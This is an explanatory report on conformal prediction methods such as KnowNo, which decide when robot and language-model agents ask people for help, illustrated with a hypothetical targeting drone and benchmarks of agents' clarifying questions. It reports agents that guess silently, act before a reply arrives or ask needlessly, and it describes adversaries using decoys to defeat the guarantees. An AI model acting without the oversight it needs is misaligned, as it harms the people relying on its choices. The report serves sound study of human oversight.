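The technical condition is exchangeability, which *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) defines as the joint probability of the cases staying the same when they are reordered. This condition is weaker than full independence, and it depends on how the cases arise, not on the model's quality.

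When the model is bad, the set still contains the right option at the promised rate, but the robot asks more questions. If a model always gave all five options 0.20, every nonconformity score would be 0.80 and the threshold would be 0.20. All five options would always survive, so the robot would ask about everything. The set would contain the right option 100 percent of the time but would never narrow the choice. Angelopoulos and Bates make the same point about scores that are pure noise, which produce a random selection of options just large enough to keep the promised rate.

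Ren and colleagues saw a milder version when they replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in kitchen tasks. GPT-3.5 was biased toward the letters D and E over A and B, regardless of which options they labelled. KnowNo still reached its 85 percent target, but the robot needed help in 86 percent of cases, up from 67 percent with PaLM 2.

The calibration set adds a second kind of uncertainty to the guarantee. The 90 percent is an average over all the sets of 19 orders the designers might have collected, but they will collect only one. The long-run rate with a single set follows a Beta distribution with parameters N + 1 − l and l, where l is (N + 1)ε rounded down. For the drone this is Beta(18, 2). Its mean is 0.90, but about 8 percent of calibration sets would leave the drone with a rate below 80 percent, and about 1 percent would leave it below 70 percent, and the designers would not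 know whether theirs was one of these.

More calibration cases narrow the range. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000, which at this error level usually puts the rate between 88 and 92 percent. Ren and colleagues used 400 and compensated by calibrating more strictly than the user asked, so that 99 percent of possible calibration sets would meet the target. For an error level of 15 percent, this means calibrating at about 11 percent, which makes the robot ask more questions.

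### Tasks with several steps

A robot that sorts three items makes three decisions, and a 90 percent guarantee at each step does not guarantee 90 percent for the whole task. If the misses were independent, the robot would get through all three steps without a miss in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, of trials. But a model that misjudges a person's taste in one food may well misjudge their taste in the next, and without independence the success rate could be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent.

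The dependence between steps also undermines the guarantee for each single step. What the robot sees at the second step depends on what it did at the first, so later situations no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, faced the same problem in a newer system, where every input to the model depends on earlier choices. A designer could allow each of the three steps a third of the total error, but Ren and colleagues reject this kind of bound as too conservative.

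Their solution is to treat a whole task as one case. For each calibration task they record the model's probability for the right option at every step and keep only the lowest:

f(task) = min over t of f(x_t, y_t)

where t numbers the steps. If the right options had probabilities of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.80, the task counts as 0.35 and its nonconformity score is 0.65. The rest of the calibration is the same as before, with N tasks in place of N single decisions. Yuan and colleagues calibrate on the lowest score in a sequence as well.

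At run time the robot can't calculate this minimum because it hasn't seen the later steps, but it can apply the same threshold at each step as it comes. This works because the lowest of several numbers is above a threshold exactly when all of them are. With probability at least 1 − ε, the right option is in the set at every step of the task.

The error level holds even though the calibration tasks only record what happens when every earlier step has gone right. As long as every set so far has included the right option, the robot has done the right thing at each step, either alone or with help, and is still in the kind of situation that the calibration covered. A robot that has put an egg on the wrong plate is in a situation that the calibration didn't cover, but by then the task has already failed, and the error level already includes that failure.

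Using the worst score across a task's steps lowers the threshold, because the worst of three scores is usually worse than a typical single score, and the worst of ten is usually worse still. A robot with a longer task therefore keeps more options at every step and asks for help more often, even at the easy steps.

### Instructions with more than one right answer

Someone who asks for a drink may be happy with any of the three on the counter. To allow for this, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whichever acceptable option the model scores highest, and the guarantee is then that the set contains at least one acceptable option. This raises the threshold, so fewer options stay in the set. The robot, when asked to "bring me something to drink", kept only the bottled tea and fetched it.

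The rule still doesn't distinguish harmless choices from dangerous ones. If the model assigns a probability of 0.45 to each of two identical screwdrivers, both stay in the prediction set and the robot asks which one to bring, even though either would do.

KnowNo also minimizes help in the sense that, if the model's scores equal the true probabilities, its prediction sets are on average as small as any method with the same guarantee can produce. Smaller sets don't necessarily mean fewer questions, though, because the robot interrupts the person once whether the set has two options or five. Ren and colleagues suggest aiming for more single-option sets as future work. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that later researchers have tuned language models to produce smaller sets and have extended the approach to teams of robots.

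### How the robots did

Ren and colleagues began with a simulated robot arm and a table with three blocks and three bowls. They wrote clear goals, then made the instructions ambiguous in one of three ways. Some instructions used odd names ("receptacle" for a bowl), some were vague about number ("a few blocks"), and some were vague about position ("next to"). The team compared KnowNo with several alternatives, running 200 trials per method.

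The closest alternative to KnowNo is Simple Set, which uses the same menu and scores but treats the scores as accurate probabilities. It adds options from the highest score down until their total passes 1 − ε, and asks for help if it has added more than one. With a target of 85 percent success, KnowNo stayed nearest to the target across the three kinds of instruction, while Simple Set did not reach it consistently. At some success levels, KnowNo needed 24 percent less help than Simple Set on the most ambiguous instructions.

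Two other methods prompted the model either to list the options that might be right or to label its own plan "certain" or "uncertain". The labels worked well at some levels of success, but neither method lets the user choose the error rate. The lists did worst, with 35 percent success when the instructions were vague about positions. Another method asked the model the same question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt, and counted the answers. It did well when the target success rate was low, but it took 20 times as much computation. In some scenes the right option never came up in 20 tries, so no setting could add it to the set of likely options.

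In the first hardware test, the sorting task, an arm had to put three toy foods on a blue or a green plate according to a person's tastes, which its instructions described only in part. The simulated person liked foods such as eggs and fruit and disliked foods such as donuts and sweets. The target success rate was 75 percent, and KnowNo and Simple Set each had 50 trials. In the second test, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched things, put them in drawers or threw them away, with a target of 85 percent.

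To make the comparison fair, the researchers loosened Simple Set's error level until the method planned as well as KnowNo in simulation, then compared how much help each needed.

| Task | Method | Task success | Cases with a question | Average number of options kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 74% | 92% | 1.72 |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 72% | 100% | 2.04 |
| Sorting food | No help | 38% | 0% | – |
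| Kitchen | KnowNo | 76% | 67% | 2.22 |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 75% | 81% | 2.38 |
| Kitchen | No help | 51% | 0% | – |

Asking for help nearly doubled success in the sorting task, from 38 to 74 percent, and raised it by 25 points in the kitchen. KnowNo's advantage over Simple Set is smaller and is that it asks fewer questions. The difference is clearest in the individual steps of the sorting task, where KnowNo asked at 58 percent of decisions and Simple Set at 72 percent. Without the loosened error level, Simple Set would have asked at 87 percent.

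The match between the 75 percent target and the 74 percent result is limited evidence that the calibration works. With only 50 trials, a robot with a true success rate anywhere from about 60 to 84 percent could plausibly have succeeded in 74 percent of them. The simulations are better evidence because they included more trials and tested several targets.

The kitchen robot missed its 85 percent target, which Ren and colleagues attribute to the hardware. The guarantee covers the choice of action, and the robot carried out about 86 percent of its actions successfully. If execution failures were equally likely whatever action it chose, the robot must have chosen correctly in about 88 percent of cases. In the sorting task, the arm dropped or missed an item once in KnowNo's 50 trials, so nearly all the failures came from choosing the wrong plate.

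The robot asked for help in 92 percent of trials but still failed in a quarter of them. Each trial had three decisions, and the robot made 42 percent of all decisions alone, so it could ask about the egg and still confidently put the donut on the wrong plate. The user had also set an error level that allowed this many failures, and a lower one would have meant even more questions.

These help rates don't predict how often a robot would ask for help in a real kitchen, because the researchers chose the mix of instructions. They drew equally from seven types, including plain requests, requests that leave the drawer unclear, requests involving bowls that might be unsafe to heat, and pronoun puzzles, such as whether the "it" that is rotten is an apple or a bottle of water. The language model also dates from 2023. A current model would probably infer that someone who likes corn and celery also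 likes carrots, so the robot would ask less often, but the model still couldn't infer that this person dislikes cheese.

### Questions the robot should have asked

Some of the questions KnowNo avoided were worth asking. In one kitchen trial, the counter held a Sprite, a Coke and a bag of chips, and the instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer." It didn't specify which soda or which drawer. KnowNo kept only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer, and acted on it. Simple Set kept three options, including putting the Coke in the middle drawer, and asked for help.

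The user happened to want the Coke in the top drawer, so the trial counted as a success for KnowNo and as an unnecessary question for Simple Set. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the model is biased towards top drawers. In their design the user was equally likely to want either drawer, so a robot that always picks the top one without asking will be wrong half the time on such instructions. The method allows this as long as failures across all instructions stay within the error level.

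Simple Set would also have done better with the order to destroy the supply truck. At an error level of 0.10, it adds options until their scores total more than 0.90. The covered truck scores only 0.83, so it adds the open truck and asks. On the plain order to destroy "the truck", it does slightly worse than KnowNo, because the first two scores, 0.48 and 0.39, total only 0.87 and it adds a third, pointless option. A method that asks more often will catch some mistakes that a method that asks less often misses, but comparing their average success doesn't show which mistakes those are.

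Ren and colleagues also tested KnowNo on a two-armed robot, using only ambiguous instructions. For example, they told it to pass a mango to a person but not which side of the table the person was on. With a target of 85 percent, the robot chose correctly 84 percent of the time and asked in 92 percent of cases. In the other 8 percent, it should have asked but picked one reading of the instruction and went ahead.

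## Where the statistical guarantee fails and how later methods respond

Ren and colleagues state four assumptions that KnowNo's guarantee depends on: new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, the text given to the language model describes the objects in the scene correctly, the robot can carry out the action it chooses, and the person answers its questions correctly. All four nearly hold in a test kitchen, but they may all fail for a drone over an enemy airfield, where the enemy has good reason to undermine the first two.

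### A promise about the average

Even if all four assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average over many cases, not any one order. Suppose 90 percent of a drone's orders concern vehicles in plain view, and its prediction set misses the right vehicle in 2 percent of those. The other 10 percent concern disguised vehicles, and the set misses the right one in 80 percent of those. The overall miss rate is 9.8 percent, so the drone meets an error level of 10 percent, even though an operator who orders a strike on a disguised vehicle faces an 80 percent chance that the set omits it.

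Real tests show the same unevenness. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, ran KnowNo with GPT-4 on household tasks, some involving a hazard such as microwaving a metal bowl. The prediction sets contained an unsafe option 7 percent of the time on the ordinary mix of tasks and 64 percent of the time on a collection of only hazardous scenes, although the share of sets containing the right action barely changed (84.5 and 83 percent).

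A designer can calibrate separately for each kind of order to give each its own guarantee, but this requires defining the kinds in advance and collecting enough cases of each. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) addresses the harder problem of a changing mix of unidentified groups, and describes shifts in real use as almost impossible to avoid.

### When conditions change

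If the enemy in the example starts disguising half of its vehicles, the drone's miss rate rises from 9.8 to 41 percent, even though the model and threshold haven't changed. If the drone was already confident about disguised vehicles, it also won't ask more questions. The enemy can do this without access to the software, by noticing which vehicles survive and making the others look like them.

There is little evidence from robots under changed conditions. Liang and colleagues also tried KnowNo on 100 scenes with unfamiliar objects and instructions. With GPT-3.5, the set contained the right action in 80 percent of scenes, below the 85 percent target. With GPT-4, it did so in exactly 85 percent. A robot with a true rate of 85 percent would score 80 or lower about one time in ten, so the shortfall may be due to chance.

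A change in conditions can also make a system too cautious. *Green SARC* (2026), a study of how to predict and limit the running costs of AI agents, set a conformal threshold on short conversations and applied it to long ones. Coverage was 98.8 percent instead of the target 90 percent, so the system rejected work it could have accepted. The same kind of shift would make a robot ask needless questions.

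The remedy in that study was adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the working error level after every case. With a target of 10 percent and the study's step size of 0.02, the level falls by 0.018 after a miss and rises by 0.002 after a hit. Nine hits therefore offset one miss, and the long-run miss rate settles at about 10 percent however conditions change. In the test, coverage returned to 90.0 percent.

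The method needs feedback on each miss, which a drone may not get. If it strikes the wrong truck, nobody may find out for days, if ever, and any tightening of the threshold comes too late to prevent that strike. An enemy could also behave predictably until the threshold has loosened, then change tactics.

Robust conformal prediction instead builds in a margin beforehand. It keeps the guarantee valid for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution, as *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) explains. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses it for safe planning, and *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) combines certified abstention with continual adaptation for language models that make decisions. A margin suits changes such as weather, wear and new furniture, where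 past variation is some guide to the future. It is less suited to an adversary, who can cause a shift larger than the chosen distance.

### How many cases a strict error level needs

KnowNo's threshold is the score in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ on the sorted list of N calibration scores. That position has to exist, so it cannot be larger than N:

(N + 1)(1 − ε) ≤ N

Multiplying out the left side and cancelling N leaves 1 − ε ≤ Nε, and therefore

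N ≥ (1 − ε)/ε

For an error level of one in a thousand, this gives the minimum of 999 cases.

With the minimum of 999 calibration cases, the threshold is the worst score on the list, so one mislabelled case can make the drone ask about nearly everything. There is also about a 37 percent chance (0.999⁹⁹⁹) that a particular set of 999 leaves the true miss rate above one in a thousand. To be 99 percent sure that the set keeps the rate within that limit, the confidence level Ren and colleagues used, 0.999ᴺ has to be no more than 0.01, which takes 4,603 cases.

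| Error level (ε) | Fewest cases for any useful threshold | Fewest cases to be 99% sure of the level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 46,050 |

Collecting 4,603 cases is harder than labelling them. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step cases, so labelling 4,603 would take someone two or three working days. But the cases must all come from the conditions of use, with the same sensors, terrain, operators and enemy. A unit that gives ten real orders a day would need 15 months to collect them, and the first cases would be out of date before the last ones arrived. Simulated orders are much quicker to produce, but then the guarantee applies only to the simulation.

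Ren and colleagues imagined a home robot collecting its calibration cases from the person it lives with, which is reasonable because a household's habits change slowly. But switching to a new language model still requires more labelling, because the model generates the menu of options and a different model produces different menus for the same cases.

### What the model knows about the scene

KnowNo's language model works from a written list of objects, supplied by an object detector or by the experimenters, and does not receive the camera image. If a drone's detector misses the second truck, the list contains only one. Given that list, the model is right to be confident that the order is clear, and the drone strikes without asking.

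An enemy can exploit this with decoys. If the enemy parks an inflatable truck beside a real one and the detector lists both, the drone asks the operator, who then has to tell them apart from the same picture. But the enemy can also move the canvas cover from the real truck to the inflatable one. "Destroy the truck with the canvas cover" then leaves a single option, and the drone destroys the decoy without asking. The result would be much worse if the enemy put the cover on a civilian truck.

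Designers can allow for ordinary detector errors by passing the calibration cases through the same detector and labelling them according to the real scene. When the detector misses the right truck, the correct label becomes "an option not listed here". The model usually gives that option a low score, so the threshold drops and the drone asks more often. This doesn't help with a type of decoy that is absent from the calibration cases.

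Other researchers calibrate the perception step. *CPNav* (2026) describes object detectors that use conformal prediction to return a set of classes, such as "truck or trailer", instead of a single label. If the detector's set omits the true class in at most 5 percent of cases and the planner's set omits the right action in at most 5 percent, one or both fail in at most 10 percent. Keeping the combined error low therefore requires a stricter error level at each stage, which means more calibration cases and more options to ask about.

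*CPNav*, published in November, removes the separate object list. A vision-language model scores possible movements as a robot searches an unfamiliar place for an object, and the calibration applies to those scores. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) replaces the fixed nonconformity score with one learned from context.

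### Carrying out the action and answering the question

KnowNo's kitchen robot missed its target because the third assumption failed. Software can catch some failures of this kind before a robot moves. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) used a language model to turn commands for a robot swarm into small programs, and a parser rejected any program that was malformed or used an action outside a fixed list. On 50 test commands, with no examples in the prompt, the parser accepted none of the original model's programs. It accepted 72 percent after the model was trained further, and 98 percent when the prompt also included two examples. The parser only checks whether the swarm can run a program, so it also accepts valid programs for the wrong target.

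*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, also from November, includes execution in the calibration. It concerns models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. A threshold again decides when the robot acts alone and when it asks an expert, but the researchers judge that threshold on complete runs of the task. A run counts as a failure whether the robot misunderstood the instruction or dropped the cup. This is probably the most useful change to the method so far, because users care whether the task succeeded, not which module failed. However, each calibration case requires more resources, and for a weapon most of the runs would have to take place in simulation or on a test range.

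Wrong answers from the person add to the error level. A single-step task can fail because the set omits the right option, or because the robot asks and gets a wrong answer. A robot with an error level of 15 percent that asks in 67 percent of cases, and gets a wrong answer to one question in twenty, can fail in about 18 percent of cases. In longer tasks, as Wang and colleagues point out, a wrong answer also puts the robot in situations the calibration never covered.

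Even a correct answer can take a task outside the guarantee. KnowNo calibrates on the acceptable option that the model scores highest, so in a task of several steps the person helping has to choose that option too. Ren and colleagues therefore list the options in order of score. If someone would be happy with any of three drinks and picks the second on the list, the answer is correct, but the guarantee no longer covers the steps that follow.

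### Unclear orders and weak models

A prediction set with two options doesn't show why there are two. Suppose a drone's operator orders a strike on "the truck with the canvas cover", and the model gives each of two trucks a score of 0.5 because it can't work out which one has the cover. Now suppose the order is only "destroy the truck". The model can tell the trucks apart, but it again gives each 0.5 because the order fits both. The threshold applies only to these scores, so the drone asks in both cases. The question is useful in the second case. In the first, the drone is asking the operator to repeat something they have already said, and the right response would be to use a better model or look again.

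Many of KnowNo's questions come from the model's weakness rather than from unclear instructions. On the household tasks that Liang and colleagues used, it asked for clarification on 88.5 percent of the unambiguous instructions with GPT-3.5 and 51.3 percent with GPT-4. Liang and colleagues' own method cannot distinguish between kinds of uncertainty either, and they warn that using it in safety-critical systems could lead to unsafe behaviour.

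Yuan and colleagues separate the two causes by splitting the score. Their system first lists what the person might want, with a probability for each possibility, and then estimates how likely each of the robot's planned motions is to be right under each possibility. In their example, a robot has to insert a block into either a left or a right hole. If the instruction could mean either hole, the robot asks. If the person clearly wants the left hole but every motion the robot can plan ends in the right one, an answer won't help, and the robot needs more training. Splitting the score reduced the number of questions while coverage stayed high. However, the method relies on the model to list the possible intentions, so if the list omits the left hole, the robot won't ask about it.

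### A test on ambiguous kitchen tasks

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that can expose this confusion. It contains 1,000 pairs of written kitchen tasks, with as little difference as possible between the two tasks in a pair. For example, in a kitchen with both ceramic and glass mugs, one task asks for coffee in "a ceramic mug" and the other for coffee in "a mug". Language models wrote the tasks and people checked them.

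In 42 percent of the pairs, resolving the unclear version depends on the user's preference, so the robot should ask. In the rest, common sense or safety settles the matter, so the robot should usually not ask. The kitchens contain about 23 objects on average, compared with three or four in KnowNo's original scenes.

The researchers calibrated each conformal method on 100 tasks with a target of 80 percent and tested it on 800. Besides KnowNo, they tried LAP, which multiplies the model's scores by an estimate of whether each action is feasible, and LofreeCP, which needs no access to the model's probabilities and relies partly on how often an answer recurs over several tries. They also included Binary, which uses the "certain" or "uncertain" labels from KnowNo's original tests. The last two columns below show the share of keywords from the user's intended action that appeared among the options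 the robot kept.

| Method and model | Asked, clear tasks | Asked, preference tasks | Intent found, clear tasks | Intent found, preference tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 28% | 6% |
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 2% |
| KnowNo, Llama-2-7B | 58% | 56% | 32% | 32% |
| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 52% | 50% | 36% | 17% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 14% | 12% |
| LofreeCP, Llama-3-8B | 75% | 77% | 44% | 29% |
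| Binary, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 69% | 33% |

An ideal robot would have 0 percent in the first column and 100 percent in the second. Every method in the table asked about as often when the task was clear as when it wasn't. LAP never asked with either GPT model. Ivanova and colleagues also measured how well the options a robot kept matched the real alternatives, such as the two kinds of mug, and no method scored 20 percent or more. The best combination, LofreeCP with Llama-3-8B, kept more options for the unclear task than for the matching clear task in 44 percent of pairs.

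Ivanova and colleagues blame overconfidence, since the GPT models gave almost all the probability to one option and only that option remained in the prediction set. This explains why the models didn't ask questions, but not why their accuracy was low. Overconfident mistakes in the calibration set should have lowered the threshold until the method met its target, as they did for KnowNo in its original tests.

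Calibration and testing must therefore have differed, and the benchmark's labels partly explain how. For preference tasks, any of the candidate objects counted as correct during calibration, but only the one the user wanted counted during testing. A model that always chose the glass mug would have looked reliable in calibration and then failed whenever the user wanted the ceramic one. This doesn't explain the low figures on clear tasks, which may have arisen because counting keywords isn't the same as checking whether the right option is in the set.

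As a check, AmbiK also tested KnowNo with GPT-3.5 on KnowNo's original kitchen instructions. It asked in 85 percent of cases and succeeded in 79 percent, close to the target. AmbiK's results are therefore poor evidence against the mathematics of conformal prediction, but better evidence that the method is easy to calibrate wrongly and that success in scenes with three objects may not carry over to a full kitchen. All four models are long out of date. A current one would surely understand the tasks better, but it would have no better way to know which mug someone prefers.

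### Reasoning before choosing

Liang and colleagues had already tried to improve the scores that go into the calibration. They gave a language model 400 past tasks with the correct options marked and had it explain why those options were right. When a new instruction arrives, the system retrieves the three most similar explanations, and the model reasons in the same way before it chooses. The conformal step is the same as in KnowNo. They compared this method, called introspective planning, with KnowNo on 200 tasks using GPT-4 and a target of 85 percent.

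| Method | Right action among options kept | Asked | Asked when the task was clear | Wrong when acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning with conformal prediction | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning without it | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Needless questions almost disappeared. But the last column is a percentage of only the cases in which the robot didn't ask, and introspective planning acted without asking more often. With either conformal method, the robot acted wrongly without asking on roughly eight of every 100 instructions. For a drone, those errors matter more than the questions avoided.

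The version without conformal prediction, in which the model lists the options it considers valid, made only about one such mistake per 100 and did better on every other measure except the total number of questions. A conformal threshold tuned to 85 percent discards correct options as long as the error rate stays within the allowed limit, so it can make a good model worse. A stricter target would narrow the gap but require more questions. The simple list has no guarantee, so a designer who prefers it is assuming that the model will perform as well in use as it did in the test.

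### Several robots

An orchestrator planning for 15 robots with 28 possible actions each has about 5 × 10²¹ joint actions to choose from, far too many to list as options. Wang and colleagues' planner, S-ATLAS, has the robots choose in turn, each taking earlier choices into account, so the model scores 15 short lists of options instead. Calibration uses the worst score in the sequence, as KnowNo does for tasks with several steps, and the guarantee covers the team's complete plan.

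In 110 simulated household missions with GPT-3.5, the plans were right in 94.6 percent of cases when the target was 90 percent, and in 96.6 percent when it was 95. The robots asked a person about only 4.4 percent of decisions at the lower target and 8.1 percent at the higher one. With the weaker Llama-2-7B, they asked about 25 and 40 percent. The tests used a new calibration set for each mission, which matches the theory exactly but would be impractical for a working team. They also assumed that every object's position was known and every action succeeded.

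S-ATLAS can also have the robots choose again in a different order before it asks a person for help. In two of five uncertain cases, a new order left every robot with a single option. Wang and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds because the order can vary in the calibration cases too. That argument is good for an order picked at random, but weaker for one kept because it removed the uncertainty. If each attempt can miss the right plan in up to 10 percent of cases, at least one of two attempts can miss it in up to 20 percent. The main tests didn't use reordering.

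### Training the model to keep fewer options

Two of the same researchers later tried to reduce questions by changing the model itself. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) repeats the conformal calibration during training and penalizes the model when its prediction set contains both the right action and a rival. The penalty is the strongest rival's score minus the threshold. With a threshold of 0.22, if the right truck scores 0.48 and the other scores 0.39, the penalty is 0.17. This trains the model to score the rival below the threshold, and the designers then calibrate again as usual.

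Trained this way, the model needed less help than models trained by ordinary methods or by an earlier conformal method. In tests on real robots, coverage held up even when the missions differed from those used in training and calibration, although the theory does not guarantee this.

The missions had correct plans that the model could learn, so a rival option was a sign of weakness. When an order is ambiguous, the rival may be what the operator wants. Suppose operators who say "the truck" mean each of two trucks half the time. A model that assigns 0.5 to each incurs an average penalty of 0.28, while one that assigns more than 0.78 to either truck incurs none, even though it is wrong half the time. The penalty therefore rewards unjustified confidence, although the ordinary part of the training pushes against this and recalibration restores the promised average.

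## How often language models ask when instructions are unclear

Conformal prediction and value-of-information methods add a rule for when a language model should ask. Most agents in use have no such rule, so whether they ask depends on the model's habits, its instructions and its harness. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, agents range from almost never asking to asking well enough to finish most tasks. Differences between older and newer models explain part of that range, but the tests also differ widely, especially in whether they invite the agent to ask.

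Studies also differ in what they count as a question. Huang and colleagues count any explicit request to the user for information, limits or permission that the task needs, even if the agent carries on without waiting for a reply. They don't count doubts that appear only in the model's private reasoning. This rule reasonably excludes a drone that identifies two trucks in its reasoning and picks one without messaging the operator. But it includes a drone that sends the operator "Which truck?" and fires before the reply arrives, so a high rate of questions doesn't show that an agent waited for the answers.

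### People building with blocks

People are a natural standard of comparison, and they don't ask much about unclear words. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* covers 100 dialogues from the game Minecraft, in which an "architect" who can see the finished structure instructs a "builder" who cannot. The players asked 182 clarifying questions, with at least one in 77 percent of the dialogues. They typically asked about details the architect had left out, such as the colour of a block or which way a row should run.

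The researchers gave the same dialogues to several language models and looked at 16 unclear references to things in the scene, such as "the red end" when a row of red blocks has two ends. The human builders had asked about none of them. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the comparison, asked about five, and the older Llama 2 13B asked about none. The prompt required the models to include a question whenever an instruction might be unclear, so this result doesn't show that the models are more careful than people. Sixteen cases are also very few, and a single person judged which questions were relevant.

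The human builders also dealt with doubt by placing the blocks and then asking "like that?", which none of the models did. This sometimes went badly. When one architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", the builder guessed wrong and had to redo a lot of work, while a model given the same instruction asked whether it meant a mirror image. An armed drone that acted first and asked afterwards could not undo a strike on the wrong target, so the low rate at which people asked about blocks is no guide to how often a drone should ask about targets.

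### Coding agents that needed encouragement

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 500 real software problems from GitHub. They had GPT-4o shorten each problem report by leaving out much of the detail, and they gave the full report to a simulated user who could answer questions. When the instructions didn't mention the user, the agents almost never asked anything, even when the report was missing essential facts.

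The researchers then gave each agent either the full report or the short one, at random, with one of three prompts. The neutral prompt allowed questions if anything was unclear, the moderate one instructed the agent to check that it had everything it needed before acting, and the strong one described asking as critical to success. A good agent would ask questions only when it received the short report.

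| Model | Neutral prompt: didn't ask when it should have | Neutral prompt: asked needlessly | Strong prompt: didn't ask when it should have | Strong prompt: asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
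| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures when the prompt became stronger. It told the two kinds of report apart 89 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 70B went from asking about roughly half of the reports to asking about nearly all of them, so it told the two kinds apart no better than chance. Deepseek-v2 asked less often when the prompt encouraged questions more strongly, and nobody has explained why.

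Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any of the three prompts. In a separate experiment that required questions, it asked an average of six per task, more than any other model. It could write useful questions but didn't when asking was optional. The required questions helped every model, some more than others. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89 percent as many problems as it did with the full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B solved 54 percent as many.

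The short reports were missing more than real vague ones usually are, because GPT-4o stripped out the error messages and bits of code that people tend to paste into even poor problem reports. The gaps should therefore have been easier to notice than they are in real work, but most of the models missed them. The researchers may have undercounted the agents that asked, because they looked for questions only in the first three turns and would have missed any agent that explored for longer before asking.

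### Claude Code in ordinary use

The main evidence from real work is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty.

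Anthropic also sorted Claude Code's stops by reason. It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13 percent of cases, to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35 percent, and to ask for missing passwords or access in 12 percent. Offering a choice can also be a way of asking a clarifying question, since the answer changes what the agent does next, so 13 percent probably understates how often Claude Code asked what the user wanted.

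Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent and user agree on a plan before the agent makes changes, may affect how often it asks. The sessions come from one product, used almost entirely for programming. Claude judged how complex each task was and why the agent stopped, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's staff could not inspect the sessions by hand.

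A larger problem is that nobody knows how many of the requests were unclear. If complex requests are more than twice as likely to be unclear as simple ones, the share of unclear requests that Claude Code asks about could be the same at every level of difficulty. The study is good evidence that an agent in everyday use asks questions regularly, but it can't show how often the agent guesses silently, because guessing looks the same in the data as following a clear instruction.

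### HiL-Bench and the gaps nobody can guess

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI developers, published *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in April 2026. The benchmark controls which instructions are unclear. Half of its 300 tasks are software repairs, and the other half are questions that the agent has to answer by writing a database query in SQL.

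Annotators started from tasks that leading models could already solve and added three to five flaws to each one. The flaws are missing information (42 percent), ambiguous information (36 percent) and contradictory information (22 percent). In one database task, the model must count "quick pit stops" without being told what counts as quick. Another task is about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

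Models must not be able to guess the missing information, so the researchers kept a task only if models that couldn't ask questions solved it at most 5 percent of the time and at least one model with all the information solved it close to 90 percent of the time. Most of the gaps become apparent only after the agent starts working. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the written task but no access to the database, its questions covered 11 percent of the gaps, compared with 63 percent when it had access.

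To ask, the agent sends a question through a tool called ask_human(). Another language model compares the question with the list of gaps for that task. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns the words "irrelevant question". According to Scale Labs' page of current results, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the system prompt tells every agent that a knowledgeable person is available and instructs it to ask when it can't resolve something from its surroundings.

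### Working out Ask-F1

HiL-Bench scores the questions separately from the finished work. Precision (P) is the share of an agent's questions that targeted a real gap. Recall (R) is the share of the gaps that it asked about. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had a precision of 56 percent and a recall of 18 percent across both kinds of task. Its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is therefore 27 percent (2 × 0.56 × 0.18 / (0.56 + 0.18)), while their ordinary average would be 37 percent. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower figure, so an agent that asks a few good questions but misses most of the gaps still gets a low score.

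An agent also can't score well by asking about everything. Elfeki and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80 percent, but its precision is 8 percent and its Ask-F1 is only 14.5 percent.

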